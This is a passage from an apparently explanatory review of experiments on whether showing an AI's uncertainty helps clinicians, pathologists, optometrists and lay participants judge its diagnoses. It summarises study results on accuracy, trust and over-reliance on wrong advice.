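| Clinicians' confidence when the AI was uncertain (1–10) | – | 7.47 | 7.69 |

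The AI's diagnosis clearly improved clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation and certainty made them agree with the AI more often (p = 0.009), but the further gain in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses could also be chance (p = 0.13), but the data are consistent with a rise of up to 11 percentage points. The combination also made clinicians more confident and more trusting of the AI, but not detectably better at using it.

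The third round gives little sign that clinicians paid attention to the AI's certainty. Their mean confidence was 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was not, a gap of 0.13 on a ten-point scale. The gap was already 0.07 in the second round, before they could see the AI's certainty, perhaps because the images that were hard for the AI were slightly harder for them too. Showing the AI's certainty therefore seems to have widened the gap by only about 0.06. Their trust in the AI's diagnosis was almost the same in both cases, at 6.95 and 6.96.

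The wording may have been too indirect. It described the evidence for individual features, so clinicians had to work out that a diagnosis with no strong feature behind it was doubtful. Clinicians also always saw the explanations last, after diagnosing the same images twice, which complicates the results. Chanda and colleagues report how often clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses, but they don't divide these into certain and uncertain ones, which would have shown whether a warning helped clinicians resist an error.

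### Warnings beside wrong diagnoses

In two other studies, the AI advice included uncertainty, but the comparison condition had no AI. The studies therefore can't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, but they do record what professionals did when a wrong diagnosis came with a warning.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to grade 115 slides of throat tissue, from normal to invasive cancer, once alone and once with an AI. The AI's grade came with a percentage, a label of high or low confidence, and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers scored the pathologists' agreement with the expert diagnosis on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On slides where the AI had high confidence, agreement rose from 0.731 without the AI to 0.809 with it.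 On slides where it had low confidence, agreement rose only from 0.522 to 0.533.

This result may not mean that the pathologists used the confidence score sensibly. If the AI is more accurate when its confidence score is high, pathologists who followed its advice equally often on every slide would also gain most on the high-confidence slides.

The missed cancers suggest that some pathologists ignored the score. With the AI's help, they missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancerous slides. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of these readings, all of them on six slides it had labelled low confidence. In five of those 19, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone. Less experienced pathologists accepted the AI's verdict that the tissue was normal or only mildly abnormal, while two specialists chose a more serious grade that still fell short of cancer. Pathologists also rejected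 a correct AI diagnosis of cancer 15 times, although the AI had labelled 12 of those diagnoses high confidence.

These are only the failures, so we can't tell from them how often a low score led someone to look again and find a cancer. Overall, the AI helped. At the average detection rates that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report, pathologists would have missed about 54 cancers without the AI and 35 with it. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but haven't yet tested it.

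Optometrists also followed doubtful advice. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London diagnosed 30 retinal scans. Ten scans came without AI, ten with a bar chart of the AI's probability for each diagnosis, and ten with both the chart and a coloured overlay that marked abnormal features. The researchers chose many cases in which the AI was wrong or gave high probabilities to several diagnoses.

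| | No AI | Probabilities | Probabilities and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference diagnosis | 81% | 75% | 68% |
| Matched it when the AI was right | – | 95% | 83% |
| Matched it when the AI was wrong | – | 28% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong and optometrists saw only its probabilities in a bar chart, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 58 of 90 cases. The chart evidently didn't keep them from repeating many of the AI's errors. But nobody saw the AI's leading diagnosis without the probabilities, so optometrists might have followed it even more often without the chart.

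The fall from 81% to 75% is weak evidence that the AI did harm. It was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it lost significance when Carmichael and colleagues left out three cases of one condition. The optometrists also saw different scans in each format, although the researchers had matched the scans for diagnosis and difficulty. Half the cases were ambiguous even to a specialist, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable, as with the knee X-rays that a panel relabelled.

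The overlay lowered accuracy further but increased trust. The AI had correctly classified one eye as healthy, because it had learned that traces of a thin membrane rarely matter. The overlay marked those traces, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. On the matched scans without an overlay, only one or two rejected the diagnosis of a healthy eye. Showing professionals more of what a model has detected can therefore lead them away from its correct conclusion.

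A cue that resembles confidence can affect people more than a stated probability. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice had no supporting citation, they switched to right advice in 34% of the cases where they could have and to wrong advice in 8%. When it had a citation, those rates were 77% and 65%, so the difference between them shrank from 26 points to 12. Measuring only switches to right advice would have missed the larger increase in switches to wrong advice. The cited advice may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the citations might not account for the whole change.

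### Plants, animals and domain knowledge

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner comparison, but with members of the public. The 201 online participants tried to identify 19 plants and 13 animals from photographs. They chose a label, saw the same labels in the order the AI ranked them, and chose again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, as a number and a coloured bar, which was the only difference between the groups.

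People were right 57% of the time with the probabilities and 52% without them. The gain was clear for plants (53% versus 46%), which most participants knew little about, but not for animals (63% versus 59%). Always choosing the AI's first suggestion would have got 59% right overall, so people who saw the probabilities could have done better just because they chose the first suggestion more often. The researchers didn't score answers separately for right and wrong suggestions, so it isn't clear whether participants became more selective about which ones to follow.

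The effect of the probabilities on people's confidence depended on how they rated their own knowledge. People who said they were good at identifying animals were more confident than those who said they were not, but the two groups were about equally confident when they saw the probabilities. The researchers' regression implies that seeing the probabilities raised confidence by roughly 12 percentage points among people who rated their knowledge at 1 out of 6, made no difference at 4, and lowered it by roughly 8 points at 6.

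This may have corrected overconfidence, because people who claimed to know more about animals weren't reliably more accurate. It didn't lead to better answers among the knowledgeable, since the probabilities affected accuracy equally at every level of knowledge. Participants rated their knowledge after finishing the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they thought they had done. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that few participants were likely to be true experts.

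The table sets out how these experiments compare.

| Study | Participants | Comparison group saw | Was uncertainty the only difference? | Did researchers score right and wrong advice separately? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | Same aid with a fixed reliability figure | Yes | Not in the abstract | Fewer stalls, more reversals |
| Jaki and colleagues | 101 health professionals and advanced students | AI diagnosis only | Yes | Not in the abstract | Better understanding, less effort |
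| Duan and colleagues | 9 physicians | AI outline only | Yes | No | More trust, faster reviews |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | AI diagnosis only | No, explanations came with it | Yes, but not by the AI's certainty | More confidence and trust, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 pathologists | No AI | No | Only for missed cancers | More cancers found, some warnings ignored |
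| Carmichael and colleagues | 30 optometrists | No AI | No | Yes | Followed most wrong diagnoses |
| Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues | 201 members of the public | Same suggestions without probabilities | Yes | No | Accuracy up 5 points |

### Why experts might gain more

Professionals' main advantage over the model is that they know things about a case that it doesn't. Most of these experiments removed this advantage by giving doctors little more than the image the AI had analysed.

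Professionals can also respond to uncertainty by finding out more. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians used several kinds of AI information to decide how to treat seriously ill patients. Moderate risk scores helped them decide when to gather more evidence. They often gave a patient a small amount of fluid and watched what happened because, as one put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". The pilots who reversed a failing response did something similar. An experiment in which participants must make an immediate diagnosis from one image can't detect this benefit.

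Expertise also helps people recognise wrong advice, though that could make a warning less necessary for experts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents assessed breast images with AI estimates, some of them deliberately wrong. The odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times as high for advanced residents as for early-stage residents. If early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, for example, advanced residents would follow about 8%. A warning could therefore prevent many more mistakes among early-stage residents if they heeded it, but the less experienced pathologists did not heed theirs.

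### Why experts might gain less

The dermatologists who rated skin lesions set aside nearly all the advice they received, and a confidence score can't help someone who does that. Küper and colleagues compare them with members of the public who had classified paintings by period in an earlier experiment. The dermatologists adopted correct advice less often and kept their own correct answers more often. The researchers suggest that expertise, higher stakes and lower trust may explain the difference, but the two tasks were also very different.

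Lack of time is another obstacle. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat the model's output as simply correct or incorrect. Making uncertainty warnings harder to ignore would also make clinicians spend more time on false alarms. At the threshold that Duan and colleagues chose, about 29% of the outlines their system flagged as unreliable were acceptable. A busy surgeon who keeps checking good outlines may start to dismiss the flags.

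Legal liability could also distort how doctors use a score. A high score might add to the pressure that two radiologists in the aneurysm study described, because a doctor who wrongly overruled a 95% prediction would find her decision harder to defend. She might then follow confident predictions to protect herself, even when she had good reason to reject them.

Finally, experts and the model may find the same cases difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined patients' gullets for signs of early cancer with an AI's help. They tended to be less confident when wrong AI advice led them to change a correct decision, and the AI's assessments of those cases were often unstable. The researchers suggest showing the AI's uncertainty but did not test this. Like Expert B, a doctor who learned that the AI was also unsure would have no better answer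 of her own, but she could still take a tissue sample or ask a colleague.

All of these professionals except the pilots work in healthcare, and people in other occupations may find it easier or harder to learn what a score means. A demand planner usually finds out how much customers bought whether or not she followed the forecast, so she can check the model's stated ranges against sales. But a judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.
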